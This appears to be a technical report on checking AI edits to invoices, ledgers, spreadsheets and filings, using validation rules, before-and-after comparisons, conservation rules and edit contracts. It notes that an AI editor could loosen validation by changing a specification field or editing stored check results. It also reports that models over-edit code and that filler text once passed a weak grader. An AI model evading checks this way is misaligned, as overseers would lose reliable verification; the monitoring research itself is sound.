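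Some of these rules only require a field to be present. In the list from Nemhandel, Denmark's e-invoicing network, BR-02 requires an invoice number, BR-05 requires a currency code, and BR-12 to BR-14 require three of the totals in the invoice above. Other rules restrict a field to values from a published list. *EN-16931*, documentation from the tax software company Vertex, includes rules that require a three-letter currency code from the international list ISO 4217. That list includes "SEK", the code for the Swedish krona, but not "Euro".

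Uniqueness is harder to test because it can depend on other files. A validator can find a repeated line number by reading one invoice, but to find a repeated invoice number it needs a list of the supplier's earlier invoices. If a model uses last month's invoice as a template and keeps the old number, the new file passes when checked alone.

Each invoice line has a VAT code that refers to a row of the invoice's VAT summary. Sovos' *Most common validation rules linked to CIUS-PT*, a guide to the Portuguese version of the standard, tells senders that the summary must include every code used on the lines. It also gives a conditional rule that any charge with the lower-rate code must have a VAT rate above zero.

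The rules with CO in their names relate several fields to one another. Two of them are sums like those in the previous section:

- BR-CO-10: BT-106 = Σ BT-131, so the stated sum of the lines must equal their actual sum.
- BR-CO-15: BT-112 = BT-109 + BT-110, so the total with VAT must equal the total without VAT plus the VAT.

If the leaflets line becomes 90.00, the lines add up to 110.00 and BR-CO-10 fails. BR-CO-15 still passes because it uses only the totals. If the total with VAT becomes 102.00 instead, BR-CO-15 fails and BR-CO-10 passes, so the failed rule helps locate the mistake. *BR-CO-10*, in the documentation of the international invoicing network Peppol, marks a failure as "fatal", which makes the rule a hard check.

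The choice of rules can depend on the file. BR-01 requires a specification identifier, which names the rules the invoice follows. The identifier matters more now that the standard has two versions. According to eConnect's *EN 16931, CIUS and PINT*, the European standards body CEN approved a new version in March 2026 that is not backward-compatible. If a validator picks its rules by reading the identifier, an AI editor could switch to looser rules by changing one field. An overseer should therefore set the version outside the file.

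### Primary keys, foreign keys and wrong references

Databases use keys to link records. A primary key is a field that uniquely identifies each record in a table. A foreign key is a field in another table that holds one of those values. Suppose the charity has a table of suppliers, in which 17 is the printer and 18 is a caterer, and a table of invoices with a supplier number in each row. Referential integrity requires every supplier number in the invoice table to exist in the supplier table.

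If a model changes the supplier on the leaflet invoice from 17 to 71, and there is no supplier 71, the invoice has a dangling reference and the check fails. If the model changes it to 18, which is the caterer, the check passes, although the records now wrongly show that the charity owes the caterer 120.00.

How often a random mistake escapes depends on how full the numbering is. If the format allows *N* numbers and *m* suppliers exist, a wrong number chosen at random belongs to a real supplier with probability

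(*m* − 1)/(*N* − 1).

If 200 suppliers are numbered between 1 and 999, a random wrong number has about a 20% chance of matching an existing supplier and passing the reference check. If the 200 numbers are scattered among a million possible ones, the chance is about 0.02%, so long, sparse keys protect much better against mistyped digits. They don't protect against a model that confuses two suppliers, because the model will copy a key that exists.

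Storing a second identifier helps with both kinds of mistake. If each invoice also has the supplier's VAT number, a check can look up supplier 18 and find that the VAT number doesn't match. A wrong supplier then passes only if the model changes both fields consistently.

Referential integrity can hold even after a serious loss of data. If the database uses cascading deletion, deleting supplier 17 also deletes all of that supplier's invoices. This leaves no dangling references, so the check passes. An invoice with a blank supplier number also passes, unless the schema requires that field.

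A database can enforce key rules, but a CSV export, which is a table saved as text, doesn't include those rules. If a model edits the export, a separate program has to check the references before anyone loads the file back into the database.

### Formula ranges in spreadsheets

Spreadsheet formulas refer to cells by position, such as B2 or B2:B4, instead of by key. Deleting the only cell that a formula refers to creates the equivalent of a dangling reference, which is easy to see because the formula shows the error #REF!. But if a range covers the wrong rows, the formula still produces a number.

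Suppose a sheet lists expenses of 120.00, 80.00 and 60.00 in cells B2 to B4, and B5 contains =SUM(B2:B4), which gives 260.00. The treasurer inserts a row for postage of 45.00, so the total should become 305.00. If the new row is between two existing expenses, the program extends the range and the total is right. If it is directly above the first expense, the range moves down to B3:B5 and the total stays at 260.00. A row directly below the last expense is also left out, as in the previous section's example, although Excel shows a warning.

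An AI agent may get a different wrong answer, because agents often edit workbooks with code. The Python library openpyxl can insert a row but doesn't adjust the formulas. If the agent inserts the postage row above the first expense, the formula still covers B2:B4, which now holds the postage and the first two expenses. The total is 245.00, and no error appears.

Coblenz, Yim and colleagues (2026) found in *Kale* that people often make these mistakes and fail to notice them. The researchers first asked five graduate students to predict what happens to a formula when someone inserts a row. Only 7 of the 15 answers were right, and nobody predicted the result of inserting a row directly above a range.

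In the main study, 25 people worked on four tasks, 12 in Google Sheets and 13 in Kale, a prototype spreadsheet that the team designed to prevent such errors. Three participants ran out of time before finishing all four tasks. The table shows how many people submitted a formula that a change to the sheet had broken. It leaves out unfinished tasks and people who never faced the problem because of another mistake.

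| Change to the sheet | Google Sheets | Kale |
|---|---|---|
| Adding classes at the start and end of a list | 7 of 12 | 0 of 13 |
| Adding a project column beside an averaged range | 10 of 12 | 11 of 13 |
| Adding students below an averaged range | 5 of 10 | 0 of 13 |
| Sorting rows that a formula refers to | 5 of 9 | 0 of 12 |
| Sorting a table that contains named cells | 7 of 9 | 0 of 13 |
| Moving the first or last row of a range | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
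| Copying a formula that needs a fixed reference | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

In Kale, a formula can refer to a single cell, a whole row or a whole column, but not to part of a column. A sum of a whole column includes new rows automatically. Kale also gives each row a hidden identifier, which works like a primary key, so an absolute reference follows its row when someone sorts the table. The design did not help with the project column, because the average there covered only part of each row.

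These rates don't show how often ordinary spreadsheets break, because Coblenz and colleagues designed the tasks to produce the problems. The participants had an average age of 23 and could not use AI tools. The difference in overall correctness between the two programs was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Still, most of the Google Sheets users submitted some wrong totals or averages that looked normal, so a person glancing at a model's spreadsheet may well miss the same fault.

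The team also examined EUSES, a public collection of spreadsheets. Of 1,726 distinct files, 677 (39%) had formulas that referred to ranges. These files are exposed to the problem, but the team did not count how many of the ranges were already wrong. They rebuilt 60 of the files in Kale, leaving out functions that Kale lacks, and took a median of 15 minutes per file.

For ordinary spreadsheets, a check can test the formula itself by finding the first and last data rows of a table and requiring the range in the total to start and end there. This catches all the faulty insertions in the expenses example, whichever tool made them. It would raise false alarms on formulas meant to cover only part of a column, such as the average for one class, so those need a separate rule.

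### Constrained decoding

A schema can also act earlier, while the model is writing. A language model produces text one token at a time by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break the schema before the choice. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens and *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, each allowed token gets the new probability

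*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*a*), summed over every *a* in *A*,

and all other tokens get zero. Suppose the schema allows only the VAT codes S and Z, and the model gives S a probability of 1%, Z 3% and forbidden tokens the other 96%. After the restriction, Z has a probability of 75%. The output will be a valid code, even though the model gave both valid codes little weight.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer a "structured output" mode that takes a schema, according to *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark of data extraction from documents. Each provider supports only part of JSON Schema, the usual language for writing schemas. A 369-field schema for company filings was too large, and none of the outputs for it were valid.

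Within those limits, constrained decoding fixes the format far more reliably than the content. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Between 78.6% and 100% of outputs fitted the schema without constraints, depending on the model, and all of them did with constraints. Some content improved as well. Two models had written receipt prices as text, and the prices were correct once the decoder forced them to write numbers.

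Other mistakes remained. One task required both a web search and an email, but the schema allowed only one action. The smallest model left out the email with or without constraints. Another model included the email but filled the body with "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." This output received full marks because the scoring checked only whether the required fields were present.

Constraining a model's output to a schema can make its answers worse. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a small model may need to write out intermediate steps, and that a rigid schema leaves no room for them.

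Models larger than Chavan's show a similar gap between format and content. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured tool calls, in which a model names a function and supplies its arguments. For Qwen3-8B, a schema raised the share of calls in a valid format by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. The Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls every time, and the schema did not improve their accuracy.

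A check is informative for monitoring only if wrong edits fail it more often than correct ones. Once the decoder enforces a rule, every edit passes the check for that rule, so passing is no evidence that the edit is right. If the schema changed only the invalid calls, about 10 in every 100 Qwen3-8B calls went from invalid to valid but wrong. A validator would have caught those calls before, but now accepts them.

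Constrained decoding is still worth using because it prevents some errors, but an overseer shouldn't also count a rule the decoder enforces as a monitor. Checks remain informative when they test things the decoder did not enforce, such as BR-CO-10, repeated invoice numbers and references to records in other files. These checks also lose their value if software fills in the answer, for example by calculating BT-106 from the lines whenever the model saves the invoice.

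### XBRL filings and the Data Quality Committee rules

Company accounts show how such rules work at scale. Public companies in the United States file their financial statements in XBRL, a format that labels each number with an accounting concept, a period, a unit and sometimes a breakdown, such as by region. The labels come from a taxonomy, an official dictionary of concepts and the relations between them.

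The Data Quality Committee of XBRL US, a non-profit consortium, writes free rules for these filings. XBRL US listed 196 approved rules in 2026, and they cover most of the same layers as the invoice validator. One rule rejects concepts that the taxonomy has retired, another tests dates against the reporting period, and a third requires assets to equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity.

The rule on negative values is a simple condition that needs a lot of detail. Accountants often print a deduction in brackets, and companies then enter it in XBRL as a negative number, although the concept already implies a deduction. XBRL US's *Negative Values* (2015) lists concepts that should not be negative and exceptions to the rule, such as adjustments between parts of a company. If a company reports accrued liabilities of −400,000, for example, it gets a message with the concept, period and unit.

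Some concepts on the original list turned out to have legitimate negative values. In 2017 the committee removed "other income", which can include an insurer's investment losses, and severance costs, which can be negative when a company reverses an earlier estimate. The rule therefore works better as a soft check than as a hard one.

The rules took effect in January 2016. XBRL US (2016) reported that the largest companies made 70% fewer errors in the first quarter of that year than a year earlier, and smaller ones made 60% fewer. This comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from other changes, and companies can change a flagged value so that it passes the check but is still wrong. Pryde (2024), the head of XBRL US, says the SEC, the US markets regulator, now tells companies when a filing triggers one of the rules in its system.

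### FinAuditing and its successors

Violations of these rules are also convenient for testing AI models, because the rules determine the right answers. *FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 218 real filings to build 1,102 cases covering the nine most common types of violation. The cases averaged more than 33,000 tokens, and 13 models were tested on three tasks without any examples to learn from.

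| Task | Cases | Best model | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find concepts that the company used wrongly | 330 | DeepSeek-V3 | 12.4% (at least one found in 20 answers) |
| Name the type of faulty relation between two given concepts | 440 | GPT-4o | 91.8% |
| Give a reported value and the value it should have | 332 | Fin-o1-14B | 13.9% |

The second task was much easier, because it named the two concepts and offered only three possible answers. In the third, a filing might report assets of 100 when their components add up to 105, and the model had to return both figures.

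The low score on that task overstates how badly models calculate. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*, studied a contest based on the same task, with 332 practice cases from the same collection. In 132 of them, the shortened filing did not contain the number the question was about, so no system could score more than about 60% by reading it. If the original models received the same shortened files, they faced the same limit. They also dated from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers capped their answers at 512 tokens.

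Wang and colleagues' claim that calculation caused most of the failures is also doubtful. In 110 of the practice cases, the right answer was the reported number with its sign reversed. A model that picks the wrong number from the filing can still be marked as making a "calculation error" if the judge accepts its choice. In the contest, at least 11 of the 12 calculation errors attributed to one of the two winning entries were on cases that probably needed no arithmetic.

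Beskorovainyi also wrote a fixed program that applies the three rules behind the task. It got 193 of the 332 practice cases right, close to the maximum of 200. On the contest's 680 test cases, which used complete filings, it scored 95.3%. It processed a set of that size in 1.4 seconds. The score is high partly because the answers came from the same rules that the program copies. Many of its remaining errors were on filings where several numbers fitted the question and the materials did not say which one was meant.

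A newer test suggests that stronger models add little when the rules already cover the error. *AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 violations of the same three rules. Fixed checks alone returned both figures correctly in 86.7% of cases, and adding a team of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents raised this to 87.7%. In a sample of 300, the agents scored 88.7% with the checks and 62.0% without them. Every case was a known violation, so the test did not measure false alarms on correct filings or cover errors that break none of the rules.

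## Checks that compare the document before and after an edit

An invariant must hold for every correct version of a document, so it can't show that an edit has removed something from the previous version. An empty ledger passes every check that reads only the ledger, because its debits and credits are both zero and it has no entries or references that could be wrong. If a model returned the charity's March file without the poster purchase, that file would be valid too, because it would be the correct ledger for a charity that never bought posters.

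A before-and-after check is a program that reads the saved and edited versions of a document and tests the change between them. The saved copy in the monitoring loop still has any content lost in the edit. In the notation of the arithmetic checks, a before-and-after check can test the vector of changes *e* directly, whereas an invariant tests only the weighted sums *Ae*. Like the bank statement, the saved copy is a record that the model can't edit, but it covers every cell instead of one account. Comparing the two versions doesn't help with errors that were already in the old one.

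### Record counts and control totals

A control total is a sum or count that a program takes before an edit and compares with the same figure afterwards. Long before AI editors, offices used control totals to check that clerks had entered every paper form in a batch. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General recommends a control sheet for each batch, with the number of documents and the total of a key field. The US Department of Defense's *FISCAM Control Objectives and Techniques* (2011) gives the aim as processing every transaction "once and only once".

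An accounting textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes several checks besides the record count. A dollar total adds up the amounts in a batch. A hash total adds up numbers whose sum has no meaning of its own, such as customer numbers. A sequence check looks for missing or repeated serial numbers.

Suppose the treasurer asks a model to put the March ledger into a new layout, which should leave every figure unchanged. Before the edit, the ledger has five entries on ten lines, its debits total 1,010.00, and its account numbers total 2,810. The table shows the entry count and both totals after each of five faulty edits.

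| Edit | Entries (5) | Debits (1,010.00) | Account numbers (2,810) | Sequence 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posters deleted | 4, fails | 950.00, fails | 2,210, fails | Fails |
| Posters entered twice | 6, fails | 1,070.00, fails | 3,410, fails | Fails |
| Posters changed to 66.00 on both lines | 5 | 1,016.00, fails | 2,810 | Passes |
| Train tickets moved to printing | 5 | 1,010.00 | 2,800, fails | Passes |
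| Leaflets and posters swap amounts | 5 | 1,010.00 | 2,810 | Passes |

A record count catches deletions and duplications but not alterations, and it misses a deletion if the model also invents an entry. The hash total catches the move from travel to printing, which the bank balance and the entry count both missed, but only because the old version had the right account. No total catches the swap of two amounts, because it leaves every sum unchanged.

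Most edits are supposed to change something, so in general the new total must equal the old total plus the requested change. If the treasurer asks for the train tickets to go from 80.00 to 90.00, the debits must rise by exactly 10.00 and the other figures must stay the same. The program therefore needs the requested change in a form it can read.

The same textbook describes one-for-one checking, which compares individual records, and recommends it only for small numbers of valuable items because it is expensive. That advice made sense when people did the comparing. A program can compare two ledgers of thousands of lines in well under a second, so control totals are now most useful where records can no longer be paired, or where one system passes only totals to another.

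### Comparing untouched regions exactly

A full comparison pairs the records of the two versions by a key, such as the entry number and the line's position within the entry, and lists which records are new, missing or different. The check fails if any difference lies outside the region that the request covers. It catches every deletion, alteration and duplication outside that region, including the earlier unrequested change to the leaflets and the swap in the table, because it compares records one by one and errors can't cancel out as they can in a sum. It doesn't catch errors inside the region, so it still passes if the model enters 900.00 for the train tickets instead of 90.00.

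Comparing the raw text of the two files would cause many false alarms, for example when 120.00 becomes 120.0 or when the rows change order. Comparing parsed records avoids this but misses anything the parser leaves out. In the OfficeEditBench tasks where a hidden worksheet became visible, comparing only cell values would have missed the change. Totals must change when their lines do, so the check has to recompute them rather than compare them with their old values. When entries are matched by number, deleting one and renumbering the rest makes every later entry appear to have changed.

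Agents that edit a file by running code need this check as much as agents that retype it. *SheetAlign* (2026), a framework for spreadsheet agents, illustrates how a program can run without errors and still modify cells that nobody meant to change.

If a document is edited many times and each version is compared only with the one before, an error missed once becomes part of the baseline for all later checks. *ConserveEdit* (2026), a system for repeated image editing, avoids this by tying its contract to the original image. Later steps can't remove a protected object or lower a threshold without a logged revision. A program can check a ledger the same way by keeping the opening version and a list of authorised changes, then confirming that the current ledger equals the opening version with those changes applied.

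### Limits on the number of changed lines

If nobody has listed the cells that may change but the rough size of the edit is clear, a check can limit the number of lines changed. Correcting the train tickets replaces three lines of the original file: the two lines of entry 3 and the row of totals. With a limit of three, an edit that also changes the leaflets fails because it replaces five lines, but one that changes the leaflets instead of the train tickets replaces three and passes. The limit catches large deletions, rewrites and duplications but misses small errors, such as a single wrong amount.

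The best evidence that models exceed such limits comes from code. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, so that the smallest correct repair was known and never touched more than two lines. In one case, changing a single line was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 also passed them, but it deleted five lines and added 60.

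The team measured excess editing as

*E* = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*),

where *C* is the faulty function, *G* the smallest repair and *M* the model's repair. The distance *d* counts the tokens that differ and divides by the length of the longer version. Across 50 combinations of models and settings, the average excess was 0.195, or about a fifth of the function. GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting passed the tests for 82.3% of the problems, yet its excess was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7.

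Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible lowered the average excess to 0.131 and raised the share of correct repairs by 2.3 points. The instruction takes almost no effort to add, so an overseer should include it whatever checks run afterwards, but it reduced the excess by only a third.

A limit on edit size can also block valid edits. Zhu and colleagues examined 100 of the largest repairs that passed the tests. Among the clear cases, 82.3% contained unnecessary changes, and the rest were valid alternative fixes. A hard limit would have wrongly flagged those valid fixes, roughly one in six of the clear cases. A soft check is better here, unless the request is as precise as the train ticket correction.

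### Conservation rules for splits and merges

When an edit reorganises the whole document, no region stays untouched and almost every line may move. The content should still survive, as when models split Hack Club's ledger in DELEGATE-52. Database designers have the same concern when they divide a table among several computers. Özsu, a database researcher, gives three rules for this in a set of course slides:

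- Completeness: every item in the original table is in at least one part.
- Disjointness: no item is in more than one part.
- Reconstruction: some operation on the parts gives back the original table.

For a ledger, one test can cover all three. Let *n*(*r*) be the number of times a record *r* occurs in the original and *n*ᵢ(*r*) the number of times it occurs in part *i*. The split conserves the content if, for every record in the original or in any part,

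*n*(*r*) = *n*₁(*r*) + *n*₂(*r*) + … + *n*ₖ(*r*).

The test counts copies of each record instead of only checking whether the record is present, so it allows for two genuine purchases with identical details. An altered record fails twice, because the original is missing and the new version has no matching source record.

Suppose a model splits the March ledger into three files. The donations file should hold entries 1 and 5, with debits of 750.00. The printing file should hold the entries for leaflets and posters, with debits of 180.00, and the travel file should hold the entry for train tickets, with a debit of 80.00. The three files should total five entries and 1,010.00 in debits. The next table shows six faulty splits. The record comparison applies the equation above, and the category rule requires the expense account in each entry to match its file.

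| Faulty split | Entries | Debits | Record comparison | Category rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posters left out | 4, fails | 950.00, fails | Fails | Passes |
| Leaflets also copied into the travel file | 6, fails | 1,130.00, fails | Fails | Fails |
| Posters changed to 66.00 | 5 | 1,016.00, fails | Fails | Passes |
| Leaflets changed to 130.00 and posters to 50.00 | 5 | 1,010.00 | Fails | Passes |
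| Train tickets put in the printing file | 5 | 1,010.00 | Passes | Fails |
| Train tickets given the printing account and put in that file | 5 | 1,010.00 | Fails | Passes |

Every entry in all six splits still balances, so double-entry checks on the three files would pass. The record comparison and the category rule together catch all six. The category rule works because the account number is part of the record. If the ledger had only descriptions, the model would have to judge which payments were for travel, and a fixed program could not confirm that judgement.

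Some correct splits need a more flexible rule. If one card payment of 30.00 covers 20.00 of posters and 10.00 of bus fares, the entry belongs in two files and the bank payment has to be divided between them. The program should then compare expense lines rather than whole entries, and require the divided bank amounts to add up to 30.00.

The same equation applies to merging, where the original files are the parts and the merged ledger is the whole. Checks on conversions must include the conversion factor. For example, if a model converts the ledger to euros, each new amount must equal the old amount times the exchange rate, rounded to the nearest cent.

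### Reversing the edit

A reversal check applies the opposite edit to the edited document and compares the result with the original. It catches deletions, alterations and duplications that the opposite edit does not undo. For the split ledger, a program can merge the three files in date order, which amounts to the reconstruction rule. When an edit is harder to reverse with a program, a language model can reverse it, as in DELEGATE-52, but the model's own errors may cause false alarms.

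Like a round-trip score, a successful reversal shows only that the edit preserved information, not that it was correct. The train tickets wrongly placed in the printing file return to their old position when the program merges the files. If a model converts a ledger at the wrong exchange rate and then converts it back at the same rate, the original amounts reappear.

Some edits can't be reversed because they discard information. Laban and colleagues worked around this by asking the model to save that information, such as the original order of sections, in a separate file. Similarly, if a currency conversion in a ledger rounds to whole euros, keeping the old amounts in an extra column would make it reversible.

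### Edit contracts in RevGuard

All these checks need a statement of what the edit may change. The treasurer's request contains it only in ordinary language, and few treasurers will write a list of permitted cells for every correction. *RevGuard*, published in November 2026, has language models write that statement and leaves a fixed program to enforce it. It works on documents in LaTeX, a typesetting language for scientific papers. Its edit contract has six parts:

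*C* = (*v*, *R*, *W*, *A*, *B*, *P*).

- *v* is the version of the document that the contract applies to.
- *R* is the set of files that the edit reads.
- *W* is the set of files that it writes.
- *A* is the set of files that the final change may touch, which must include everything in *W*.
- *B* is the maximum number of changed lines.
- *P* is a list of exact pieces of text, each tied to a file, that must survive.

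One task in the benchmark is to change a paper's title and nothing else. Its contract allows changes to at most two lines in one file and protects the author's name and the labels of two sections. A similar contract for the train tickets would allow changes only to the March file, limit them to three lines, counted as above, and protect every line of the other entries.

A language model first compiles the instruction into a draft contract, using a limited view of the files. A second model with a separate prompt then reviews the draft and proposes a revision. A fixed program combines the two versions. It keeps the draft's protections unless they conflict with text that the instruction says to replace, and it confirms that each protected piece of text exists in the document.

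The editing model prepares its change in a staging area, where it can't loosen the contract. At the preview step, a program compares the staged change with the contract and issues an identifier calculated from the old version, the contract and the new content. The commit step saves the change only if that identifier still matches. If a colleague has altered the files in the meantime, the commit fails and the model must start again from the current version or roll back.

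The main test had 144 episodes, covering 12 tasks, two editing models (GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5), three sources of contracts and two repeats. Each task included a planted fault, such as a deleted citation or an unrequested change to another file, and none of these faults reached a saved document. Edits succeeded in 46 of 48 episodes with a contract from the compiler alone, 46 of 48 with a reviewed contract and 44 of 48 with a contract written by the researchers. The 144 episodes cost $11.85, or about 8 cents each.

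A larger test of 900 runs compared contracts with ordinary ways of editing. It used 30 new tasks and added Gemini 2.5 Flash as a third editor. The researchers later ran the same tasks with Git, the standard version-control program, which merges changes that different people make to the same files. The table includes both sets of results.

| Method | Successful edits | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
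| Model rewrites the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Patch without any guard | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Patch tied to the file's content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Contract without review | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract with review | 151 of 180 | 0 |
| Git merge | 53 of 180 | 123 |

Rewriting the whole file let no faults through but rarely completed the task. Git merged cleanly in 176 of its 180 runs but still saved 123 faults. On tasks where the only difficulty was a colleague's simultaneous change, Git succeeded in all 36 runs without saving a fault. It succeeded in 17 of the 144 runs on the other tasks. Git checks whether two sets of changes conflict in the text, so it doesn't flag a deleted citation that conflicts with no other change.

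The zeros for contracts are less surprising than they look because the task types include write scope, exact preservation and the number of changed lines, which the contract also tests. The results show that enforcement works when the contract covers the fault. The researchers planted the 132 faults, so the results don't show how often models damage documents or how often a model's own mistakes would fall outside the contract.

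Review by a second model had mixed effects. In the main test, it raised the number of contracts with the right permissions from 24 to 31 of 48 without weakening any protection. In the larger test, reviewed contracts led to fewer successful edits than unreviewed ones. In one run, the reviewer kept protecting text that did not exist in the file, and the system stopped before editing began. The researchers had required a complete contract in every run, so the larger test was inconclusive by their own rules. A corrected version installed a valid contract in all 48 episodes of a follow-up test.

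Contracts can also be too strict. One instruction was to replace a dummy title, but the compiler had protected a longer passage that contained it. One editor refused to make the change, and another kept the old title in a comment and failed the task. The researchers' own contracts did slightly worse than the models' contracts, which the researchers attribute to the same tension between safety and usefulness.

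An edit can also satisfy a contract but change the wrong text. In the follow-up test, a model had to change a section heading but instead changed the same phrase in a comment higher up. The edit changed two lines and no protected text, so the preview accepted it.

Nobody has tested this system on ledgers or spreadsheets. The tasks were short, local edits to LaTeX files, and all three editors were small models. A ledger contract could be more precise because individual cells can be identified by their keys, but a large reorganisation would need conservation rules instead of a line limit.

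### Values that should have changed

Protecting everything outside the request causes a different problem when other values depend on the one that changes. If the printer corrects the quantity of leaflets on an invoice, the line amount, subtotal, VAT and total must change too. A contract that permits only the quantity to change would block the correct edit and accept one that leaves the invoice inconsistent.

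Kikuta (2026), in *What Else Needs Fixing?*, tested whether models find these dependent values. The benchmark, from September 2026, has 150 documents with about 10, 50 or 100 elements each, in nine fields that include invoices, travel plans and project schedules. A simulated user builds each document in conversation with a model and then asks for one local change. The model must return a list of changes, and it succeeds only if the resulting document matches the reference exactly. The changes follow six patterns:

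| Pattern | Requested change | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Quantity on an invoice line | Line amount, subtotal and later charges |
| Substitution | An employee's role | Permissions, approval limit and training |
| Adding or removing | Delete a task from a schedule | Links, later dates and the task count |
| Threshold | Daily volume of data | Storage settings, if the volume crosses a limit |
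| Dates | Start of a trip | Every date set relative to the start |
| Status | Mark an invoice as paid | All fields that depend on payment |

Six models, given both the document and the conversation, completed between 68.3% and 93.0% of the 120 test cases in a single attempt, with GPT-5.4 mini doing best. With most methods, most errors were missed changes rather than unnecessary ones. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite tendency in code, but their models fixed isolated bugs and returned whole functions. The six models here returned only a list of changes, which probably discouraged rewriting.

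Invariants catch some of the changes that an edit should have made but didn't. For example, the sum rules for invoices catch a stale subtotal, and referential integrity catches a link to a deleted task. A comparison with the old version catches neither, because the subtotal and the link haven't changed. An overseer needs both kinds of check, because the comparison catches the opposite error, a change that the edit should not have made.

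Other dependencies are harder to test because the document doesn't contain them. In one case the user had asked for a hotel check-in "three days after the trip begins", but the document recorded only the date. If the start of the trip moves, a program that reads only the document can't tell whether the check-in should move too. Qwen3.5-122B completed 81.7% of cases with the document alone and 90.3% when it also had the conversation. If the document stored the rule next to the date, a program could check it like any other invariant.

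Kikuta also had each model produce three answers and then selected one, either by asking the model to choose or by taking the answer closest to the others. This raised completion by 2.2 to 9.7 points. Keeping only the changes that all three answers shared made the results much worse, because it threw out correct changes that some answers had missed. The conversations were synthetic and every case had one definite answer, so disputed cases in real work may be harder.

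Another approach is to list the dependencies before editing. Spreadsheet formulas already provide this list, since each one refers to the cells it uses. *LEDGER* (2026), a system for editing long text documents, builds a graph of dependencies with the help of a language model and uses it to find the passages an edit may affect. A checker could use a similar graph to require a program to recalculate, or a person to review, every value that depends on the edited one.

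Prose is the hardest part to cover. Suppose the charity's annual report includes the sentence "Travel was less than a third of our spending in March." This is true when train tickets are 80.00 out of 260.00, but at 90.00 out of 270.00 travel is exactly a third. The sentence contains neither amount, so a search for the old figure won't find it. In *EditPropBench*, Kruthof (2026) tested five AI editing systems on such cases in synthetic scientific papers. In one example, a dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80, but the text still calls it "neither tiny nor sprawling". The best system updated 70.5% of these indirect descriptions and the worst 14.8%. Find-and-replace updated none, although it handled three-quarters of the required changes in a set that also included easier cases.

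## Where the rules come from and what more rules cost

The charity's ledger needs only a handful of checks, but a large organisation may need hundreds. XBRL US has 196 rules for company filings alone. Someone has to write and maintain each extra rule, which also takes computer time and can raise false alarms. Computer time is usually the smallest of these burdens.

### Rechecking everything or only the changed rows

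Suppose a company's ledger has 100,000 entries of two lines each, and every line counts towards three sums: its entry, its account and its column. Rechecking the whole ledger takes 3 × 200,000 = 600,000 additions. If the program has stored the sums from the last accepted version, it can update them instead:

new sum = old sum − old amount + new amount.

Correcting the price of a train ticket changes two lines, and each line is part of three sums. Each changed line requires one subtraction and one addition in each of its sums, so the update takes 12 operations.

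The ratio is large but rarely matters, because an ordinary computer does 600,000 additions in well under a second, while a language model often takes several seconds to produce an edit. Rechecking everything is also safer, since it doesn't rely on the stored sums being right. If the model returns a whole new file, the program has to read every row anyway to find out which ones changed.

Updating stored results is more useful for checks whose running time grows faster than the document. A search for near-duplicate payments that compares every pair of *n* entries needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 5 billion for 100,000 entries. Comparing one changed entry with all the others needs 99,999. An overseer who relies on stored results should keep them where the model can't edit them and run a full recheck from time to time.

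### Rules written by hand

Statistical agencies have used programs to check survey returns since the 1960s, so they have long experience with large rule sets. The United Nations' *Statistical Data Editing* (1994) describes several kinds of rule, such as that a person's age must be between 0 and 120 and that the fields of a farm must add up to its total area. The US Department of Agriculture also flagged figures that changed too little. The total weight of slaughtered hogs should vary from week to week, so if it barely changes, someone may have copied the previous figure. A similar check could catch an AI editor that enters last month's amount for this month's electricity bill.

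The same volume reprints a 1976 paper by the statisticians Fellegi and Holt, which reduces all such rules to one simple form, a combination of values that must not occur. One of their examples is a rule that anyone who is 15 or younger, or in elementary school, must be single and must not be the head of a household. It becomes four forbidden combinations:

- 15 or younger, and head of a household
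- 15 or younger, and not single
- in elementary school, and head of a household
- in elementary school, and not single

An expert who can't program can write rules in this form and can add or remove one without changing the others, but someone still has to think of each rule. In the charity's records, for example, a payment to the printer recorded under travel might be a forbidden combination.

### Rules mined from past data

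A program can also look for rules in examples. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, describe the best-known tool for this, Daikon. They built it for software, where it records the values of variables while a program runs. It can also read spreadsheets saved as CSV files, according to Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*. Applied to a table, the method has five steps:

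1. Record the values in every row.
2. Fill in a fixed list of templates with each column, pair of columns and triple of columns. Templates include *x* = *a*, *a* ≤ *x* ≤ *b*, *x* ≤ *y* and *z* = *ax* + *by* + *c*.
3. Test each candidate rule on one row after another, and drop it at the first row that breaks it.
4. Remove survivors that could easily be coincidences or that follow from other survivors.
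5. Report the rest as likely invariants.

The 2007 version checked for 75 kinds of invariant. Most candidates fail early, which saves time, but the running time still grows with the square of the number of variables.

In one test, Daikon analyzed runs of a short program that added up 100 random lists of numbers. It found that the result always equalled the sum of the list, which was the purpose of the program. It also found that the variable *N* always equalled the length of the list, a condition that the textbook specification had left out. But it also reported an accidental rule, that *N* was always between 7 and 13, because the researchers had only generated lists of those lengths. When they used lists with more varied lengths, Daikon no longer reported that rule.

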